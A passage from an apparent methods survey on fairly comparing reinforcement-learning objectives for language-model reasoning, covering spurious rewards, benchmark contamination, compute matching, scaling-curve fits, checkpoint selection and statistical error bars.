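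The cancellation also fails for continuous rewards, because a group that RLPR's filter drops would have contributed an update, so dropping it changes the average. Yang and colleagues prove that with rewards between 0 and 1 and a threshold on their spread, the filter biases the remaining advantages whenever it shifts the expected group mean. The threshold is therefore part of the objective for a verifier-free arm. Papers should report it for each arm, along with the share of prompts it removed and the average answer length for the prompts it kept.

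### When random rewards raise the score

Training with each objective from the same starting model removes the largest confounder in comparisons between released models. The ranking of objectives can still depend strongly on which starting model is used, as research on random rewards shows.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems and varied only the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

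| What earned the reward | Change on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Random rewards assigned by coin toss contained no information about which answers were right, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. On Llama and OLMo models, scores stayed roughly flat or fell with random and wrong rewards. The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

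Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it could not run it, and these answers were correct much more often than the rest. Training with any of the rewards soon raised the share to around 90%, though it later declined with correct rewards. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

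That explains why the habit helps but not why random rewards strengthen it. If rewards are independent of the output, the expected policy gradient is zero, because updates that raise and lower each output's probability cancel on average. Shao and colleagues, in the February 2026 revision of the paper, attribute the effect to clipping, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token with probability 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08, but clipping blocks updates that would lower its probability further once it falls below 0.72. A token with probability 0.01 can reach both limits. Random updates therefore no longer cancel, and on average they make likely tokens more likely.

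Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains, although scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. Clipping never takes effect in Zhou and colleagues' pipeline, so it could not inflate scores there, but training could still inflate them by drawing out the model's existing habits in other ways.

### Contaminated benchmarks

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation: that Qwen2.5 had seen the test questions during pretraining. They gave each model the first 60% of each problem and checked whether it could write the rest word for word.

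| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Nobody could solve most of these problems by reasoning, because the questions are incomplete.

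Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model. They conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards seem to work on Qwen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

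Part of the gain may reflect a starting score that was measured too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowers the base model's score, and that training with random rewards mostly restored the score it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also object that *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers reported starting scores below those in official releases and standardised tests.

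Later work makes it harder to attribute all the gains to contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's sources and found that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. According to *Checking the Checkers*, researchers on this side of the debate consider the clipping bias too small to provide a signal, find gains on models outside the Qwen family, and attribute those gains to the strength of the starting model.

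*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of the starting model more directly by comparing two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. One came from the end of general pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, when the model's developers had begun adding more selective, task-focused data. Both learned from the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. The test was synthetic arithmetic, so neither could have memorised the answers. Each row below summarises 16 runs.

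| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so the difference comes from the model, not the quality of the rollouts. In the second row, one run produced most of the mean gain. It rose 66.5 points to reach 80.0, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5-point mean, while the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that random rewards are unreliable on clean problems, but it also shows that random rewards can occasionally produce a very large gain without memorised answers.

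Mao and colleagues also report two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic test before training. With correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from the first checkpoint and 55% from the second. A comparison of objectives that started from the first checkpoint would probably find no difference, because neither objective would improve the model much.

### What one model family can show

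The explanations differ on whether random rewards bring out code, stored answers or some wider ability, but in all of them the model largely had it already. A comparison that uses one model family may therefore rank objectives by how well they bring out what those models already contain. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards brought its MATH-500 score within 7.7 points of the score from training with correct rewards. An objective that beats another by 2 points in that setting may have taught the model more, or may only have moved it towards code faster.

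Zhou and colleagues used newer Qwen3 models for their main experiments, so the contamination figures for Qwen2.5 do not directly apply. Their MATH-500 results would still be more convincing alongside results on a test written after the models' release.

Testing several model families gives a better idea of how widely a result holds. RLPR beat a rule-based verifier by an average of 0.7 points on Gemma, 3.8 on Llama and 1.0 on Qwen across seven benchmarks, so the Llama result alone would have suggested a much larger lead than the other two families showed. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' greedy-decoding results on DeepScaleR with groups of 32, the log-probability reward scored higher than the binary reward on Llama but slightly lower on Qwen.

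### A procedure for data and starting models

A team comparing two objectives can check most of these problems with a modest number of extra runs.

1. **Train on filtered and unfiltered data.** The unfiltered set should be a random sample of the same size as the filtered one, so that quantity does not differ as well. If the ranking changes, the filter suits one arm.
2. **Score short and long answers separately.** An average over both can hide an arm that fails completely on long ones. A verifier arm needs a model as judge for long answers, and the team should check a sample of its decisions by hand.
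3. **Use two model families.** The team should filter the questions once and give both families the same list, since a limit in tokens would select different questions for each. At least one test should be newer than both models.
4. **Add an arm with random rewards.** It should use the same prompts, number of steps and settings as the others.

Testing two objectives on two datasets with two model families takes eight runs. Adding a random-reward run on the filtered data for each family brings the total to ten, before repeats. The random-reward runs need repeats most, because Mao and colleagues' results show that the outcome can vary widely from one run to the next.

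For a verifier arm, shuffling the rewards within each group is better than setting each one by coin toss, because it keeps the number and size of the rewards and removes only the information about which rollout earned which. VeriFree's update also trains the model directly on the reference answer, so the model would still learn from correct answers if the rewards were shuffled. An uninformative VeriFree arm has to drop the answer term too. Running VeriFree with shuffled rewards, both with and without the answer term, would show how much of its improvement comes from rewarding good traces and how much from training on the reference answers.

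If the arm trained with random rewards improves nearly as much as the others, that combination of model and test is of little use for comparing the objectives, and the team should choose another first. If it stays at the starting score, the gains in the other arms come from the information in their rewards.

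## How long to train, and what counts as equal cost

Two arms with the same data and starting model can still get different amounts of training. Papers usually stop every arm after the same number of optimiser steps, which is easy to arrange. But a step can use much more compute in one arm than in another, and an arm that scores higher after a few hundred steps may score lower after several thousand.

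### Five ways to match the budget

Researchers can match arms on steps, rollouts, generated tokens, GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) or wall-clock time.

| What the arms share | What can still differ | Arms that benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser steps | Rollouts per step, their length, extra models | Those with expensive steps |
| Rollouts | Length, extra models | Those with long traces or an extra model |
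| Generated tokens | Extra models, cost of the training pass | Those with an extra model |
| GPU-hours | Quality of the code | Those with well-optimised code |
| Wall-clock time | Quality of the code, number of GPUs | Those that run well on many GPUs |

A rough calculation shows how much these measures can differ. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) estimates that a model with $N$ parameters uses $2N$ operations for each token in a forward pass and $6N$ for each token it trains on. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model writes 1,000 tokens per rollout, and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier reads 500 tokens to judge each answer. Generation and training take $8N\times1{,}000=6.4\times10^{13}$ operations per rollout, and the verifier adds about 2%.

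A VeriFree arm needs neither a verifier nor a sampled answer. But if its traces are 30% longer than the verifier arm's, it uses about $8.3\times10^{13}$ operations per rollout, or 27% more, assuming it computes the probability of the reference answer during the training pass. Matching the arms on steps would give VeriFree 27% more compute, and matching them on compute would give it 21% fewer steps.

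Skipping the sampled answer saves little when answers are shorter than seven tokens. It saves much more on proofs, where the traces in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' log-probability runs shrank to a few tokens, so a sampled proof would have made up nearly all of the generated text. Their supervised arm generates no rollouts, so it can't be matched to the other arms on rollouts.

The number of operations also predicts training time poorly. Generation accounts for a quarter of the operations in the formula. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, and generation took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU-hours. At low concurrency, much of that time is spent reading the model's weights from memory for each new token. Longer traces can therefore take more GPU time than the operation count suggests.

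Running an extra model can also add a lot of time. In *The Weakest Link* (2026), the methods that ran a teacher model took up to about 23 hours on one accelerator, while GRPO without a teacher took about 16. In 23 hours, GRPO could have trained for roughly 40% more steps.

The starting point for counting GPU-hours also matters. *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) compares its method, TRAPO, with others at equal GPU-hours, and TRAPO earns higher rewards despite completing fewer steps. One of the other methods has a supervised stage of 336 GPU-hours followed by 840 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The paper includes both stages in that method's total but counts only from the start of the second stage when it compares rewards, which favours that method.

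### Progress per rollout and rollouts per hour

Equal steps are an especially poor match when batch sizes differ, because a run with twice the batch has used twice as many rollouts after any number of steps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the two sources of speed:

$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=\frac{dJ}{dN}\times\frac{dN}{dt}.$$

Here $J$ is the score, $N$ now stands for the number of rollouts used, and $t$ is time. In their GRPO runs on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, doubling the batch size without changing the learning rate increased the number of rollouts needed to reach a target score by 67%. Training took longer overall, even though the rollouts came faster. When they raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, larger batches needed about the same number of rollouts, up to a limit,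 and reached the target in up to 29% less time.

The same reasoning applies when comparing two objectives. If one arm needs 20% more rollouts than the other to reach 60% accuracy but processes 30% more per hour, it takes $1.2/1.3$, or 92%, of the other arm's time. It would therefore look worse on a graph of accuracy against rollouts but better on a graph of accuracy against hours.

Wei and colleagues found that whether PPO or GRPO needed less compute depended on the batch size. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the terminal tasks for 200 updates with each method, using one training seed per setting. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512 rollouts. PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 in about a quarter of the GPU-hours (91 against 342), even though PPO also trains a critic. With batches of 2,048, the methods tied, and GRPO used 18 to 29% less compute.

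### A study of the whole training curve

Instead of comparing arms at one budget, researchers can compare their curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this. Their main experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and every 100 steps they measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same dataset. They fitted the results with a sigmoid curve:

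$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $C$ is the compute spent. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

The ScaleRL experiments had three stages. The first changed one design choice at a time in a pipeline similar to GRPO, with 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run, and the best choices were combined into a recipe called ScaleRL. The second undid one of those choices at a time, with 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Each curve was fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked against the rest. The third trained larger versions, one of them for 100,000 GPU-hours.

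| Choice | Early single-change runs | Later, larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the final layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little difference at 8B, but better on a larger model |
| CISPO loss in place of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling | Similar ceiling; $B$ of 2.01 against 1.77 |
| Generating rollouts continuously during updates | Similar ceiling, reached faster | Similar ceiling, reached faster |
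| Advantage normalisation | Little difference | Similar ceiling |
| Batch of 2,048 in place of 768 | – | Ceiling of 0.645 against 0.610, but slower |
| Response limit of about 32,000 tokens in place of 14,000 | – | Ceiling of 0.645 against 0.610, but slower |

CISPO uses truncated importance sampling instead of clipping, so every token stays in the update. Three repeat runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Undoing any single choice in ScaleRL changed the ceiling by less than that.

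The first two rows are consistent with an interaction between the loss and the precision fix, though they look contradictory. Khatri and colleagues report that the fix, which reduces the mismatch between the sampling and training engines, helps losses like GRPO's and DAPO's much more than it helps ScaleRL's. The paper is inconsistent about whether continuous generation shifts the ceiling. Its main text describes the ceilings as similar, but an appendix lists continuous generation among the few choices that shift the ceiling.

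The difference in $B$ has a fairly small effect. If both losses had the same midpoint and ceiling, then at four times the midpoint compute CISPO would have made 94% of its eventual gain and DAPO 92%. DAPO would need about 21% more compute to reach 94%. Before the midpoint, DAPO would be ahead, because CISPO's steeper curve rises more slowly at first, so $B$ alone doesn't show which arm is faster in a short run.

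For the 100,000-GPU-hour run, a sigmoid fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and one fitted to the whole run gave 0.655. This is strong evidence that a stable run can be predictable. However, the sigmoid has no term for collapse, so no fit to the earlier scores of the study's GRPO recipe would have predicted that it would become unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

The early ceilings are also less certain than the later ones. Khatri and colleagues usually leave the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits, so a 4,000-hour run supplies only around 15 measurements. Most of the evidence comes from training one 8B model on mathematics, though they also trained a larger model and added code problems. Their validation problems come from the training distribution, and small-batch runs stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their validation scores kept rising. They compared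 ways of learning from right-or-wrong rewards, so the study doesn't show whether a probability or log-probability reward would change the ceiling.

### How two curves cross

Suppose two arms both start at 0.2 with $B=1$. The first has a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 1,000 units of compute, and the second has a ceiling of 0.7 and a midpoint of 3,000.

| Compute | Arm one | Arm two |
|---|---|---|
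| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.325 |
| 3,000 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 7,000 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 10,000 | 0.564 | 0.585 |
| 100,000 | 0.596 | 0.685 |

The curves meet where $0.4/(C+1{,}000)=0.5/(C+3{,}000)$, which gives $C=7{,}000$. A comparison that stops at 3,000 would correctly show that arm one learns faster up to that point and is the better choice for a budget of that size. It would not show which arm is better at 100,000. Likewise, VeriFree's faster rise over about 3,000 steps is evidence about runs of that length, but it does not show which method is better in much longer ones.

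Arm one's lead peaks at about 1,100 units and then shrinks, so a run to 3,000 units would hint at the crossing. But a shrinking lead doesn't prove that the curves will cross. If arm two's ceiling were also 0.6, the lead would shrink towards zero and arm one would stay ahead.

Fitting a curve to the early scores may not settle the matter either. A third curve with a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 2,400 reaches 0.318 at 1,000 units, where arm two reaches 0.325. Ordinary noise could hide that difference of less than one point, but by 100,000 units the two curves are more than nine points apart. Early in training, with $B=1$, the gain is roughly $(A-R_0)\,C/C_{\text{mid}}$, so the early scores mainly determine the ratio of the eventual gain to the midpoint.

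Such crossings happen in practice. In Khatri and colleagues' fitted curves, the smaller batch has made about 90% of its eventual gain after 8,000 GPU-hours, while the larger batch, which has the higher ceiling, has made only 37% of its own. In the *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which covers three models and about 120,000 GPU-hours, runs with few rollouts per prompt improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with more did better at larger budgets. That team measured compute in rollouts because nobody can know before training how many tokens a model will write.

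### Whether short runs predict long ones

Researchers have since disputed how far such fits can be trusted. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve chess puzzles and fitted a straight line to the score against the logarithm of compute. The line describes only the part of the curve they measured. They chose not to estimate a ceiling because they argue that a sigmoid's ceiling is unreliable unless the run is long enough for the score to level off.

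Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of curve in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, fitted the curves up to step 200 and continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Up to step 200 the two fits were often almost indistinguishable, with an average $R^2$ above 0.99, so a close fit to the early data couldn't show which curve to extend. After step 200, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted. Adding 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 mathematics problems was enough to change which curve predicted better. Predictions were also more accurate on mathematics benchmarks than on coding and planning.

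Forecasts from even shorter runs do worse. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs and scored their predictions of the rest. Repeating the last value scored 0, and a perfect forecast scored 1. The best curve-fitting method scored 0.62 on the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, but 0.13 on reinforcement-learning runs. The best language model, which also read each run's settings and code, scored 0.43 on the reinforcement-learning runs. When the task was to choose which reinforcement-learning runs to continue, the forecasts did no better than keeping the runs that were already ahead.

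These results don't refute those of Khatri and colleagues, who used the first half of long, stable runs and averaged 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems, whereas Zhao and colleagues used a shorter initial part of each run and whatever rewards each project had logged. Most comparisons of objectives are probably closer to the conditions in Zhao and colleagues' study.

In a more encouraging result, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that removing the last 30% of the data from its main run lowered the fitted ceiling by only 1.6%. But that fit uses the cumulative share of problems solved, which can never fall and so gives a smoother curve than accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that predictable scaling does not exist for arbitrary environments.

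The most direct way to check the ranking is to train the two leading arms well past the planned budget. If the second-place arm is still catching up when the money runs out, the paper can report the first-place arm's lead at that budget and leave the final ranking open.

### Choosing each arm's checkpoint

Papers often report each arm's best checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from a training run. Picking the best checkpoint raises scores by chance, as picking the best of several hyperparameter settings does, and it raises noisy scores more. Once an arm has stopped improving, the best of ten independent measurements will on average be about 1.5 points too high if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, and about 3.1 points too high if it is 2 points. Two equally good arms with these noise levels could therefore appear about 1.5 points apart. An arm with more saved checkpoints gets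 a similar advantage.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) measured the effect of the checkpoint-selection rule by rescoring 24 arms. Scoring arms at their peak checkpoints instead of at a fixed common budget added an average of 1.98 points to the comparison methods and 1.71 to the paper's own. In this case the bias slightly favored the comparison methods. The new methods kept their main leads, but several methods less than a point apart changed order.

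Choosing checkpoints on separate validation problems removes most of this inflation, because luck on the validation set doesn't carry over to the test. *AIPO* (2026) evaluates checkpoints this way every ten steps for 200 steps, with the same validation problems and selection rule for every arm. Wei and colleagues chose their mathematics checkpoints on 500 held-out problems but used the final checkpoint for the terminal tasks.

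Even a clean validation set doesn't settle how to score an arm that collapses. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) notes that under its rule, a comparison method that gets worse late in training can still be scored at an earlier peak, so it examines stability separately. Scoring at the peak is fair to someone who would stop training there, but it hides the collapse. Zhou and colleagues' JEPO arm finished below its base model on the web data. If the untrained model had counted as a checkpoint, the best-checkpoint rule could have selected it, and the table would have shown no change instead of a failure.

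Each arm also takes a different amount of compute to reach its peak. If one arm peaks at step 80 and another at step 200, their selected checkpoints used unequal compute, even if both arms ran for 200 steps. A table can show this by listing each arm's score at the common budget, its score at the selected checkpoint, and the GPU-hours used to reach that checkpoint.

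## Measuring the result and judging whether a gap is real

At the end of training, the 8B VeriFree model scored 67.2% on MMLU-Pro and the model trained with a verifier scored 65.9%. Zhou and colleagues would get a different gap if they repeated the experiment with new random choices and new questions, so a reader needs to know how much the gap would vary by chance before crediting the 1.3 points to the objective.

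### Three sources of chance variation

Scores can vary by chance for three reasons. A test includes only some of the questions it could have, and some selections suit a model better than others. A model that samples its answers may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Training again with a different seed and otherwise identical settings also produces a different model.

Let $a(x)$ be the chance that a trained model answers question $x$ correctly. If the test has $N$ questions and the model answers each one $K$ times, the variance of an arm's score is roughly

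$$\underbrace{\frac{\operatorname{Var}_x[a(x)]}{N}}_{\text{questions}}+\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}_x[a(x)(1-a(x))]}{NK}}_{\text{answers}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}_{\text{training}}.$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the first two terms across many tests. More questions shrink both, and more attempts per question shrink only the second. Neither shrinks the third, the variation between training runs, because a lucky run raises the score on many questions at once.

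Suppose a model solves 10 of 30 AIME questions with probability 0.75 each and never solves the other 20, so it averages 25%. With one answer per question, the standard deviation of its score is 4.6 points from sampling answers and, separately, 6.5 points from the choice of questions. With 32 answers per question, the standard deviation from sampling answers falls to 0.8 points, while that from the choice of questions stays at 6.5. Treating the 960 answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 points, less than a quarter of the correct value. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, notes that standard errors that account for grouping by question can be more than three times those that assume independent answers.

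A published error bar usually covers only some of these sources:

| Error bar | Questions | Answers | Training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over repeated tests of one model | No | Yes | No |
| Standard error calculated over questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spread over training seeds on one fixed test | No | Yes | Yes |

An unexplained "±" could mean any of these. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) states that its intervals don't include variation between training seeds. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) reports the variation between training runs and between repeated tests in separate tables.

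### The numbers behind two published gaps

A score of 66% on MMLU-Pro's roughly 12,000 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.66\times0.34/12{,}000}$, or 0.43 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt2$ times as large, or 0.61 points. The 95% interval for VeriFree's lead would then run from 0.1 to 2.5 points, which just excludes zero.

But both arms answered the same questions and probably got many of the same ones wrong. Only questions that one arm got right and the other got wrong affect the gap. Suppose these make up 20% of the questions, or 2,400. A lead of 1.3 points then means VeriFree was right on 1,278 of them and the verifier arm on 1,122. The paired standard error is about $\sqrt{2{,}400}/12{,}000$, or 0.41 points, and the interval narrows to between 0.5 and 2.1 points.

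Measuring how often two arms disagree requires question-by-question results. Readers without them can use a rule of thumb that Wang drew from more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one score, so the paired standard error here is about 0.43.

The gap between these two models is therefore probably real, but one run per arm can't measure how much scores vary with the training seed. If each arm's score varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the total standard error of the difference rises to 0.82. The interval then runs from −0.3 to 2.9, which includes zero, so the experiment does not show which objective is better.

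On AMC, the 8B gap looks much larger, with VeriFree at 67.5% and the verifier arm at 57.5%. The test has 40 questions, so the 10-point gap is four questions, and its standard error is about 10.8 points if the arms are independent. A paired comparison wouldn't make the gap significant either. Even if VeriFree solved every question the verifier arm solved plus four more, two equally good models that disagreed on four questions would have a one in eight chance of one model, either one, getting all four right.

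Small tests can also strongly affect an average. Across the nine benchmarks, VeriFree leads by an average of 2.5 points at 8B, and those four AMC questions account for 1.1 of those points. Because the average is unweighted, one AMC question counts as much as 300 MMLU-Pro questions.

Pairing helps most when each model also answers every question many times. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that with one answer per question and no pairing, the gap between two models near 50% accuracy must be 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing alone or averaging over many answers alone lowers this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

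### How many training runs

Measured seed variation differs considerably between papers. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points over three seeds in the average score on six mathematics benchmarks. For models trained to write code, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points at 32B and 0.7 to 1.0 at 7B. But in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three supervised fine-tuning runs that differed only in seed scored up to 7.7 points apart, which is more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the paper.

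*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) illustrates the risk of relying on one seed. In the main experiment, its proposed method, Cue-GRPO, beat GRPO by 1.0 point on AIME questions with one attempt per question, but it trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with two other seeds. With 256 attempts per question, Cue-GRPO led on all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. The evidence that Cue-GRPO helps is therefore much stronger for many attempts than for one.

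For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\delta$ at the 5% level, each arm needs about

$$n\approx16\,\Big(\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}}{\delta}\Big)^2$$

runs. A 1.3-point gap needs about 3 runs per arm if the seed's standard deviation is 0.5 points, and about 10 if it is 1 point. The formula is slightly optimistic for very small numbers of runs. Reducing the variation can save more compute than adding runs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about small-budget training, describes a change of number format that cut the spread to about a third and one seed budget from 56 to about 6.

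The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual interval for the mean of $n$ runs as $\bar X\pm t_{n-1}\,s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the runs. The interval extends $9.0s$ on either side of the mean with two runs, $2.5s$ with three, and $1.2s$ with five. Similarly, *CRAX* (2026) found that seeds beyond the fifth added little on most of its simulated control tasks.

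Using the same seeds for both arms can narrow the interval further. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the new method beat GRPO at 1.5B by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three shared seeds. These gaps have a standard deviation of 0.17, although the two arms' scores varied by 0.46 and 0.60. Shared seeds may not always help this much, because the arms' rollouts diverge soon after training starts, and three gaps give only a rough estimate of their spread.

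Ranking the runs by their results also works, and it doesn't assume that the results follow a bell curve. In *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026), each of five runs of the new method beat each of five GRPO runs. If two methods were equally good, their runs would separate this completely, in either direction, only 0.8% of the time. The figure is 10% with three runs per method and 3% with four, so this test needs at least four runs per method to reach the 5% level.

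Much of the standard advice on confidence intervals predates reasoning models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. The paper combined this with a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the runs at random within each task, allowing repeats, and recomputes the overall score each time. The middle 95% of those scores is the interval. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), several widely cited improvements on the Atari 100k video-game benchmark vanished or reversed under this analysis.

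Both tools need care with language models. The interquartile mean would hide a collapse in one run out of five. With three runs on one test, a 95% bootstrap interval spans the lowest to the highest score. If the noise is symmetric, that range contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

### What survived "A Sober Look"

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the noise from testing, not training, by running each of nine released models 20 times and changing only the seed for sampling answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in the text, but most of those in their final results table are between 2 and 7 points on AIME and AMC, and below 2 on MATH-500. They recommend at least ten test runs on benchmarks as small as AIME.

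They then varied the test settings:

| What they changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which limits sampling to the likeliest tokens | Up to 8 points |
| Computing cluster | Up to 8 points for a 1.5B model and 6 for a 7B model on AIME24 |
| Evaluation software | None for one model, 4.5 points for another on AIME24 |

Some of the hardware effect is probably chance. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, as most of their AIME results were, sampling noise alone would typically spread the five averages over 3 to 6 points. But hardware can affect results even without sampling. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the batch size or the number of GPUs alters a reasoning model's answers under greedy decoding, because an early rounding difference can change the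 rest of the reasoning.

Instruction-tuned models also did worse without their chat template, and short output limits cut off answers, especially to long problems.

The next table gives part of their standardised retest. The first three models share one starting point, and the last two share another.

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
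| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |

Of the models other teams trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. Training from Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised MATH-500 scores a lot, but Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points on AIME24 and only 0.1 on AIME25. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting, though contamination of the older test could also explain it.

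The "±" values here are standard deviations of single test runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. DeepScaleR leads by 8.3 points on AIME24, with a standard error of 2.6 from sampling, and FastCuRL, another model in the same group, leads by 7.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. The opening figure of "A Sober Look" compares average gains with the spread of single runs, which makes sampling noise look more damaging than it is. Neither standard error includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and AIME24 has only 30 questions.

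A second retest, by Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave similar results. Open-RS3 scored 30.9% on AIME24, close to the 29.7% above and far below the 46.7% its makers had reported. But DAPO's 32B model scored 51.6%, higher than the reported 50.0%.

### Under-reported starting scores

An arm's gain also depends on how well researchers tested the starting model. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared reinforcement-learning papers with official Qwen figures or with those in "A Sober Look". In most of the papers the starting scores were far too low, and in several the trained model scored below the properly tested starting model. Chandak and colleagues suspect that the low starting scores came from poor answer formats, unsuitable temperatures, short token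 limits and a lack of worked examples in the prompt.

Two of the papers reported these results on MATH-500:

| Training | Starting score, reported | Starting score, "A Sober Look" | Score after training | Gain, reported | Gain over the higher start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
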